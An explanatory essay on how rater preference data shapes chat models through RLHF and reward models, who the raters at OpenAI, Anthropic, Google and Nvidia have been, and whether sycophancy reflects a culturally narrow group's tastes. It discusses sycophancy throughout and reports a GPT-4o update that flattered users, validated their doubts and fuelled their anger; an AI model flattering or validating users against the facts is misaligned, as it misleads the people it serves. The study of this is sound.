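# Cultural skew in the preference data behind chat models, and whose preferences sycophancy reflects

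## How raters' choices become a chat model's idea of a good answer

Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in stages. The first stage produces a base model, a language model that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Later stages turn it into an assistant. In one of them, people called raters (or annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) read two or more replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The records of their choices are called preference data. The developer uses these records to adjust the model so that it produces more replies of the kind the raters preferred. This adjustment is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

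The raters whose choices train a chat model are particular people, each with their own schooling, first language and ideas about manners. They rate answers for pay, following someone else's instructions. Researchers often describe the resulting model as aligned with "human preferences", which leaves open whose taste in answers it has learned and whether that taste is related to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

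Preference training mostly changes a model's style. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3, a fully trained assistant, also names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. According to Lambert, an earlier stage of training teaches the question-and-answer form, a newer kind of reinforcement learning builds skill on tasks where a program can check the answer, and preference training supplies the style, including the warmth that users now expect.

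### One comparison, followed through

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Lambert offers two possible replies. The blunt one says the user will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one says the situation is stressful and the reaction is normal, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and says it is fine to rest. Neither reply contains a mistake, and a rater who reads both picks the warm one.

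The dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but usually not the reason for the choice. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the winner is only better than the alternative on the screen and need not be good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that offices change hands and the user should check. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, perhaps because of the name, because of the caution, or because it sounded more careful. The record looks the same in all of these cases, and only a large number of other comparisons can distinguish between the explanations.

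The standard procedure goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each. When they checked, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. So for a good share of the data, the "preferred" reply depended on which contractor got the task.

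People cannot judge every reply that a model writes during training, so developers fit a stand-in. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the score. What ties scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

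Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two replies score the same, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. A reply that leads by one point is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. When a rater chooses the warm reply over the blunt one, fitting pushes the warm reply's score up and the blunt one's down. Because the same network scores every reply, this also changes the scores of similar replies.

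In the last step, the chat model writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Liu and colleagues define the objective as the average score minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the chat model has drifted from its starting point. Without the penalty, the chat model tends to produce replies that score well but that people dislike, such as long or repetitive ones. No rater needs to look at anything during this step. If a user who is nervous about an exam later gets a warm reply, that is partly because a reward model predicted that a rater would like it.

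### One score for all raters

The formula rests on some strong assumptions. It gives each reply a single score for a given prompt, which rules out circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences are sometimes circular, since a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. More important here, r(x, A) includes the prompt and the reply but nothing about who is choosing. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. The formula can therefore only treat disagreement between raters as noise.

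Suppose, for example, that people in group P pick the warm reply 90% of the time and people in group Q pick it 20% of the time.

| Rater pool | Picks the warm reply | Fitted score gap, warm minus blunt |
|---|---|---|
| P only | 90% | +2.20 |
| Q only | 20% | −1.39 |
| 70% P, 30% Q | 69% | +0.80 |
| 30% P, 70% Q | 41% | −0.36 |

A gap of +0.80 is too small for P and has the wrong sign for Q. Changing the mix of the rater pool (all the raters behind one dataset) can put the blunt reply ahead even if no one's taste changes. This is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the fitted score to a hidden social welfare function, an economist's term for a rule that weighs people's interests against one another. It also says that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

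Researchers also cannot recover the groups afterwards from pairwise comparisons alone. A 69% preference for one reply is equally consistent with two opposed groups and with a single population that has a mild preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that no number of pairs can reveal the mixture, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more replies. Researchers have also built reward models with an extra term for the rater's background, but these require someone to have recorded that background.

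The formula uses one score for all raters, but that score depends on the prompt. A reward model can therefore in principle favour warmth in one language and bluntness in another, provided that raters who know both settings made the choices it was trained on.

### Approval from other quarters

Developers' preferences also shape a chat model, partly through the instructions they give raters. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Developers also write down how the model should behave, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, regroups the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

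Preference data also comes from users, for example when they click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added these clicks as a reward signal alongside existing ones, such as those for correctness and safety. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the clicks, together with other changes in the update, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

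Some raters are now AI judges, which are language models that score or compare replies in place of a person, often against a written list of criteria. Lambert reports that many teams use AI feedback because human data costs so much, and that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Much of the evidence about human raters comes from published datasets and older systems, and outsiders can't measure how much weight human raters carry in a current commercial model.

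### What counts as sycophancy

Early definitions of sycophancy focused on truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular one to Sharma and colleagues, who call a model sycophantic when it favors answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This misses cases in which no fact is in dispute. A better working definition comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), who in *From Preference Data to Personalization* define sycophancy more broadly as agreeing with or validating a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

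A user who believes that Jacob Zuma was still South Africa's president in 2020 might ask for a paragraph on his policies that year. Ramaphosa had replaced him in 2018, so a model that writes the paragraph without correcting the mistake is being sycophantic about a fact. Social sycophancy protects the user's self-image. The nervous presenter, for example, might now plan to leave the talk to a colleague without warning and ask whether this counts as looking after oneself. A model that praises the user's self-respect and never mentions the colleague has made no factual error, but it has endorsed conduct it should have questioned. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) observes that social sycophancy need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgement.

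Now suppose the model itself names Zuma as president in 2020, the user objects that it was Ramaphosa, and the model rightly accepts the correction. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) count a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (a belief, a wish, a picture of themselves), the reply moves towards that cue, and the move makes the reply less accurate or less independent, or leaves out a correction that was due. Accepting a sound correction meets the first two conditions but not the third. The same is true of the warm reply to the panicking user, since sympathy with a real worry doesn't make the reply less accurate. A study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will therefore overestimate how common it is.

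### The argument in four steps

Psychologists faced the sampling problem long before chat models existed. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who made up most research subjects. They cite a count in which 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They reviewed comparative experiments on matters from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that WEIRD people were often outliers. They deliberately left out personal values and emotional expressiveness because researchers already expected those to vary. Their review is a good reason to worry about narrow samples, but it isn't evidence of which chat replies people in different societies like.

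Carried over to chat models, the worry becomes an argument:

1. The raters are a narrow group.
2. Groups differ in what they approve of.
3. Training carries one group's approval into conversations with everyone.
4. Sycophancy is part of that approval-seeking.

Conclusion: sycophancy reflects a narrow group's preferences, and "human preferences" is a misnomer.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the make-up of the feedback group can shape the model significantly, and that a uniform group may leave it geared to that group's expectations. But they also describe sycophancy as RLHF amplifying the evaluators' biases and one-sided opinions, which confuses adopting the raters' opinions with agreeing with the user. If raters think nerves are no excuse for missing work, and the model lectures a user who thinks otherwise, it is favouring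 its raters' opinion over the user's, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. Raters produce sycophancy only by passing on a preference for replies that side with the user, whatever the user thinks.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. A rater pool may be narrow in schooling but wide in nationality, so it matters which kind of narrowness the argument depends on. A narrow pool also does little harm if people everywhere prefer the same replies. Henrich and colleagues themselves allow generalising from a narrow sample when there is good evidence that people vary little, or when the sample is near the middle of the human range.

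Raters' preferences may have only a limited effect on a chat model, since written instructions, user feedback and AI judges also shape it. In an early test of how well reward models predict the choices of people they haven't learned from, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The drop is small, but all the contractors had come through the same hiring process and worked from the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward models transfer as well between cultures.

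The link to sycophancy looks the weakest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement is small, and sycophancy could come more from users' clicks or an AI judge's criteria. People in every culture may also reward agreement to about the same degree, in which case sycophancy would reflect something close to a general human preference even if the first three steps were all true. The objection to the phrase "human preferences" would still hold, because it depends only on those three steps. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own model, InstructGPT, followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

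## Who the raters have been

The argument starts from the claim that raters are a narrow group, usually described as Western, educated and English-speaking. A pool can fit one part of that description without fitting the others. For example, a graduate in Dhaka who judges English replies is educated and speaks English but isn't Western. Developers have published enough about a handful of pools to check each part separately, although most of the figures come from small voluntary surveys.

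For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired raters to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. They found the raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. Ouyang and colleagues used Upwork and Scale again for InstructGPT.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relied mostly on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 US-based workers who tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies and marked the more harmful of each pair. A separate group of about 30 regular workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, took the company's high-priority tasks. The MTurk half usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. Google, for its early chatbot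 LaMDA, had 116 people in the United States judge the safety of replies one at a time.

The largest pool of raters worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and gives their locations separately for each kind of task.

| Rater pool | People behind the figures | Nationality or location | College degree or higher | Language of the task |
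|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 21 survey respondents | 45% American, 30% Filipino, 5% British | 85% | English |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 respondents from about 40 raters | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, 5% Canadian | 89% | At least 96% English |
| Anthropic red team, 2022 | 324 workers, 115 of them surveyed | All in the US | 66% | English |
| Anthropic regulars, 2022 | 28 respondents from about 30 raters | Half from a US-only MTurk pool, half from Upwork | 71% | English |
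| LaMDA safety raters, 2022 | 116 raters | All in the US | 77%, including two-year degrees | English |
| HelpSteer3, general | Part of 6,400 raters | 57% US, 17% UK, 11% Canada | – | English |
| HelpSteer3, coding | Part of 6,400 raters | 25% US, 20% India, 15% Egypt, 3% UK | Work experience required | English |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Part of 6,400 raters | 13% China, 7% South Korea, 6% US, 4% UK | Fluency required | 13 languages, with reasons in English |

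The two OpenAI rows give nationalities and the rest give locations, so a Filipino living in Texas would count under the Philippines in the OpenAI rows and under the United States in the others. The figures also count each person equally, though a few people can do most of the work. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their roughly 300 workers carried out some 80% of the attacks.

### Education and English

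There is good evidence about the raters' education. Among InstructGPT's respondents, 52.6% had an undergraduate degree and another 36.8% had a master's. Ganguli and colleagues compared their workers with US census data and found that 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the population. So even a pool drawn from a single country was more educated than that country's population.

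Newer projects require raters to have relevant education or experience. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for rating science questions and software engineering experience for rating code, with lower requirements for the general pool. The usual description of raters also leaves out age. Around three-quarters of the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey were under 35.

English also dominates, both in the prompts and in what the job requires of raters. Ouyang and colleagues used a language classifier that labeled 96% of their prompts as English, and they think the true share may be 99% or more. They usually told raters to skip tasks beyond their expertise, but raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Translation may be adequate for checking whether a reply answers the question, but it is a poor way to judge whether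 the reply is polite, since it easily loses forms of address and degrees of formality.

Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3, their public dataset, with eight earlier general-purpose ones. Only one of the eight, Open Assistant from 2023, covers languages other than English. HelpSteer3 has 8,063 multilingual comparisons, about a fifth of its total. But every rater had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words of English, so someone who spoke only Korean could not rate Korean replies.

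Wang and colleagues chose the dataset's languages to match a collection of prompts that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023. Chinese comes first, followed by Korean, French and Spanish. Arabic and Hindi are missing, although 15% of the raters who judged code were in Egypt and 20% were in India.

### Western in some pools and not in others

The usual description of raters as Western doesn't fit their nationalities well, and InstructGPT is the clearest case. The percentages that Ouyang and colleagues published fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Canada. Only the three Americans and the Canadian are Western in the ordinary sense. Counting the Albanian, the Brazilian, the Colombian and the Uruguayan as well brings the total to eight, which is still a minority.

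The survey is small and leaves out more than half of the contractors. If all the missing contractors had been American, the full pool would have been about 65% Western, so the survey alone can't settle the matter. However, Ouyang and colleagues also describe their raters in general as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, which makes a heavily Western pool unlikely. They may be using "Southeast Asia" loosely. Their ethnicity table has no South Asian category, which left Bangladeshis with few better options, and over half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian even though only four were Filipino.

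OpenAI's earlier pool was more American. Stiennon and colleagues say their raters spanned a range of nationalities but were more likely to be white and American, and about half of those who answered were American or British. A handful of people joining or leaving could produce the whole difference between the 2020 and 2022 pools, so it may not reflect a trend.

Anthropic's pool is much closer to the stereotype. The company tried recruiting MTurk workers internationally, but spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse, so it kept to US-based workers. It never compared the two groups systematically. It also chose its regular raters largely by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that good writers are also good judges. Selecting raters for sophisticated English tends to favor educated native speakers.

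In HelpSteer3, the raters' locations varied widely by task. About 57% of the general raters were in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom. Adding Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland brings the total to 89%. The same six countries supplied 90% of raters for science questions, 36% for code and about 15% for multilingual tasks (the country table lists the UK under two codes, which have to be added together). About a third of the multilingual raters were in East Asia.

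The figure of 77 countries somewhat overstates the raters' diversity where manners are concerned. Sympathy, bluntness and tact come up mostly in general conversation, where the English-language pool is most Western. Coding raters are the most mixed of the English-language groups, but their instructions concerned things like whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Scale AI recruited both groups, so it could find people outside the West when the job called for programmers. Wang and colleagues were hiring for skill, whereas the public datasets PRISM and Community Alignment used deliberately broad pools.

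The multilingual raters' scores cluster around "about equal", while raters in the other groups more often called one reply clearly better. This difference may come from the vendors or the prompts rather than from a cultural difference in willingness to judge. A different firm, Translated, managed all of the multilingual raters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the replies differed less in quality. Any dataset that recruits each culture through a different supplier calls for similar caution, because differences between vendors can be mistaken for differences between cultures.

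"English-speaking" fits every rater pool, and "educated" fits every pool that reported its raters' schooling. "Western" fits Anthropic's red team, Google's safety raters, HelpSteer3's general pool and about half of OpenAI's respondents in 2020. InstructGPT's raters were educated but mostly not Western, so they only partly fit the psychologists' acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

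### Raters as stand-ins for researchers

A good counterargument is that the raters' nationality matters less than it seems. OpenAI's raters in Manila or Dhaka had passed tests set by OpenAI's researchers and were following instructions written at a company in San Francisco. They were not asked for a Filipino or Bangladeshi view of a good answer. On this view, they were stand-ins for the researchers, and the preferences in the data are Western regardless of the raters' nationality.

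The best evidence that raters applied the researchers' preferences comes from the summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary as one they themselves judge to be good, and explain that they hired raters because they couldn't do all of the comparisons themselves. New raters went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It gave them regular feedback, including shared calibration questions and sometimes video calls about disagreements, and fired the lowest performers. In one subset of the data, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

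Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors in a similar way. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several replies to a prompt, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded those answers from 1 to 7. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and a 6 for the writing.

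One further question asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they couldn't legally hire on demographic criteria, so they used this question to get a team with broad coverage. But the raters also had to pass tests based on the researchers' own answers.

While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations. These instructions probably matter more for sycophancy than the raters' nationality does, because a rater in any country who follows the training rule may choose an obliging answer over a correct one.

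The evaluation instructions address some cultural differences directly. They tell raters not to assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the American one. They also ask for kindness and respect towards other people. For borderline cases, they suggest that raters consider which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. People's ideas of good service depend on the service they are used to, so raters can follow this rule exactly and still judge replies by their own idea of good manners.

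Ouyang and colleagues concede much of this in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?". They write that the instructions, the fact that this was a paid job, and who was paying all shaped their raters' preferences. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the data, through the instructions they wrote and the edge cases they settled in a shared chat room.

The prompts also reflect the preferences of OpenAI's customers, who wrote about four-fifths of those used for the reward model. The raters wrote most of the rest, and they could not see where a customer meant to use a reply. The customers were not typical users either, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees and so tilted towards people in their networks. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think it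 impossible to train a model that suits everyone at once. They suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority, it may be right to give more weight to raters from that minority, but they had little means of doing so with about 40 raters and usually one judgement per comparison.

### How far the reply goes

The reply shows that OpenAI strongly influenced the ratings. It doesn't show that screening made foreign raters judge responses just as the researchers would, and some of OpenAI's own results suggest that they judged differently.

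Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among the screened raters, which suggests that the screening didn't produce the consensus. They also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters.

This last result is little evidence of whether people from different places would agree on how gently to correct a mistake. GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, and people from almost anywhere could agree that a reply which does the task is better than one which doesn't. Still, the screening test can't explain whatever the unscreened raters had in common.

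A similar complication appears in the summarisation data, where the reward model did not improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with the researchers. Those raters may have been careless more often. If their tastes had been consistently different, removing them should have helped the model predict everyone else's choices, at least a little.

The reply also doesn't apply to Anthropic, which did not select workers for agreeing with its researchers. It largely let workers use their own sense of what was helpful or harmful, and when it checked afterwards, its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. But Anthropic's pool was mostly American, so the reply isn't needed to explain how its data could be Western.

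### What 73% agreement can hide

Pairs of InstructGPT's raters disagreed in 27% of cases. Whether the raters' backgrounds mattered depends on why they disagreed, and very different causes can produce the same rate of disagreement.

If every comparison is equally hard and each rater independently picks the more popular reply with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 73% when p is about 0.84. Each rater then picks the less popular reply about one time in six, and no group of raters has different preferences from the rest.

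Now suppose everyone agrees on 46% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the other 54%. The agreement rate is 46% plus half of 54%, which is again 73%.

In a final hypothetical case, the raters form two camps of equal size. Raters in the same camp always agree, and the camps take opposite sides on 54% of comparisons. Two raters picked at random are in the same camp half the time, so the probability that they agree is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.46, which is again 73%.

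A change in the mix of raters would change which reply wins only in the case of the two camps. To find out how close a real pool comes to that case, we would need to compare agreement within nationalities to agreement between them. The surveys don't allow this because Stiennon and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues and Anthropic all collected demographics anonymously. We know roughly who the raters were, but we can't link their backgrounds to their choices. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't examine how a worker's background affected the attacks for this reason.

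Much of the disagreement may have been noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Pooling votes cancels random errors but would tend to preserve a stable split between groups of raters. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, compared with roughly 65 to 80% otherwise, depending on difficulty. People with opposed values don't usually settle most of their differences through discussion, although a small team in one office is a poor test of cultural disagreement.

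The subject matter of the prompts also suggests that a rater's nationality should matter less for most of them. In InstructGPT's data, 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. Most of the others were requests to write, summarise or answer something. But every reply has a tone. A summary or a cooking tip can be brisk or effusive, and a rater who likes one style will reward it whatever the topic.

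Disagreement is even harder to study in HelpSteer3, because the procedure removes much of it. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each comparison and kept the three closest together. If even those were far apart, they dropped the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The remaining ratings have a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

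Filtering out raters who disagree with the others seems sensible for code, since an outlier has probably overlooked a bug. But on a question about how to treat an ageing parent, the outlier may be the only rater from a place where the answer is different. Because the filter treats both cases the same way, even a pool with many nationalities can produce data in which a minority view hardly appears.

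It seems fairer to call these raters educated users of English who worked to one company's standard than to call them Western. They are still a narrow group, but if that is right, part of the narrowness comes from the developer, and hiring raters in more countries would not remove that part. Large differences between nationalities in how raters judged responses, in a pool like InstructGPT's, would show that this reading is wrong, but nobody outside the companies can check for them.

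### What is public about today's raters

Most of these figures are several years old, and companies have become less open since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data is among the topics companies disclose least about. Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including what instructions it gave to the people who produced it. For InstructGPT, those instructions mattered at least as much as where the people lived.

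Scores differ greatly between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, a group that includes the makers of the best-known assistants, averaged 36. Among the six companies covered in all three editions of the Index, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second to last in 2025. Its decline is especially unfortunate here because it had surveyed its raters for both the 2020 and the 2022 projects.

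Some developers may have no human raters whose demographics could be surveyed. Wan and colleagues note that several companies in the 2024 edition said they used no human labour to create their training data. These companies may use AI judges or data from elsewhere in place of raters.

Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge and label data, either directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest models available to do it instead. They take this as a sign that expert judgement is still worth paying for. Their own project also relied on experts, requiring degrees for science and work experience for code.

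Hiring of this kind deliberately selects more educated raters, but its effect on nationality is less predictable. Scale AI sets pay partly by the skill a project needs and partly by the local cost of living, which gives clients a reason to look for skilled people in cheaper countries. The coding pool, with its many raters in India and Egypt, fits that pattern. The general pool doesn't, and it includes few raters from countries that are often mentioned in discussions of data work. The Philippines and India each supplied 3% of the general raters, while Kenya appears only in the multilingual group, at 0.6%. Filipinos had made up 30% of OpenAI's respondents in 2020 and 22% in 2022, but the clients and tasks were different, so the contrast is better evidence about who was hiring than about the industry as a whole.

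Expert raters may also have less influence on a model's tone. A company hires a chemist to compare two explanations of a reaction because she can judge whether they are correct, and if only one is, her taste hardly matters. When both are correct, she still has to choose, and she may well pick the one that is friendlier to the student.

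## Whether people in different cultures prefer different answers

To find out whether people missing from a narrow rater pool would have chosen differently, researchers need data that links each choice to the person who made it. The early OpenAI and Anthropic projects lacked these links, but two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include them.

### PRISM and its shifting rankings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In the other countries, the team ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share.

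Each participant answered a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with chat models. Two could be about anything, two concerned something important to the participant, and two something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so PRISM's participants applied their own standards, whereas OpenAI's raters were arguably standing in for the researchers.

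Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each one outscored the others in the same person's ratings, then repeated the ranking for each region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The order also changed with the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

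Some of the differences between the regional rankings are probably due to chance. When the team drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the groups differed a good deal over which of the top ten models came out ahead. The regional rankings come from 1,246 people in seven regions, an average of fewer than 180 per region. Models with nearly equal scores can also move several places when their scores barely change.

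People also chose their own topics, so two regions might rank a model differently because they asked it different things. Americans, for instance, asked about abortion more often than participants anywhere else. Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by finding groups of people who had typed nearly the same opening message. One group, which included seven religious and seven irreligious participants, had asked whether God exists. People in such groups still preferred different replies. This is good evidence that preferences differ between individuals, but it doesn't show that they differ between countries.

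In a further experiment that bears more directly on skewed pools, Kirk and colleagues let small groups from the American sample pick a favourite model, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 100 men made choices that suited the whole sample less well than the choices of mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better than mixed groups for the sample as a whole, but worse for participants who weren't white. A skewed pool can therefore pick a model that suits people well on average but serves those left out of the pool poorly. Even the most popular model, shown beside three others, was the first choice only 45% of the time.

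### What recruiting in English leaves out

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still leans white, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. Brazilians who can discuss a topic like abortion with a chatbot in English are probably not representative of Brazil as a whole.

Using English may also make the people who do take part answer more alike. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, tested this with 3,419 students in 24 countries. Half the students in each country got a questionnaire in English and half got it in their own language. Differences between countries were smaller in English on 64 of the 68 questions, and the reduction was statistically significant on 58. People may shift their answers towards the culture whose language they are using, or they may choose safer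 answers when they are less sure of the words.

Answering in English probably affects scores more than choices. In a later study (Harzing 2017, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*), students picked the best solutions to short workplace problems. English reduced the differences between countries only slightly, and the reduction was significant for only a quarter of the solutions. Picking one of two replies is closer to this task than to giving scores, so the larger problem with recruiting raters in English may be that it excludes people who don't know the language well enough to take part.

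### Five countries in their own languages

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) reports a survey that avoids most of this problem. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Participants read translated prompts and replies, except that half of the Indian participants chose English over Hindi. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, which were everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother.

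Each prompt came with four short replies. Three varied along one dimension of values, with one reply at each end and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, where most of the research team works. Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

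Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 if the reply was at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 if it was balanced and 1 if it was at the other end, then averaged each person's scores. The averages varied widely within every country, but their distributions were similar across the five countries. The two dimensions explain a good deal of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not explain differences between countries here. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A request for a packing list, for example, separates countries far less than a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

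The individual averages are less reliable than they look, because each is based on only about three to five choices. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts used these two dimensions, or roughly seven each if the split was even. The main analysis also leaves out every prompt where the person picked the default reply, which happened between a third and three-fifths of the time. Someone who picks three replies at random has a 30% chance of an average within a sixth of one end of the scale. A group of people choosing at random would therefore look varied, and their scores would cluster around "balanced", as the real ones did. Some of the variety within countries must be noise, though the survey can't show how much.

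### Between countries and within them

Countries differ most clearly in the choices that the main analysis leaves out. Americans picked the default Llama reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

Careless answering is unlikely to explain a gap this size. If Indians had the same taste as Americans but some clicked at random, about 72% would have to do so to bring the figure down to 35%. The reason Americans liked the default reply is less clear. It usually leaned towards secular and self-expression values, but it was also the only reply the model wrote without instructions to display a value, so it may simply have read more naturally. Translation may have reduced that advantage outside the United States.

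Even so, nationality accounts for little of the variation in these choices. With all prompts treated alike and countries weighted equally, differences between countries make up about 3% of the variance in whether a person picked the default reply. The other 97% is variation within countries, which includes differences between people, differences between prompts and noise. A randomly chosen American and Indian would differ on whether to pick the default about 53% of the time, compared with about 48% for two Americans and 46% for two Indians.

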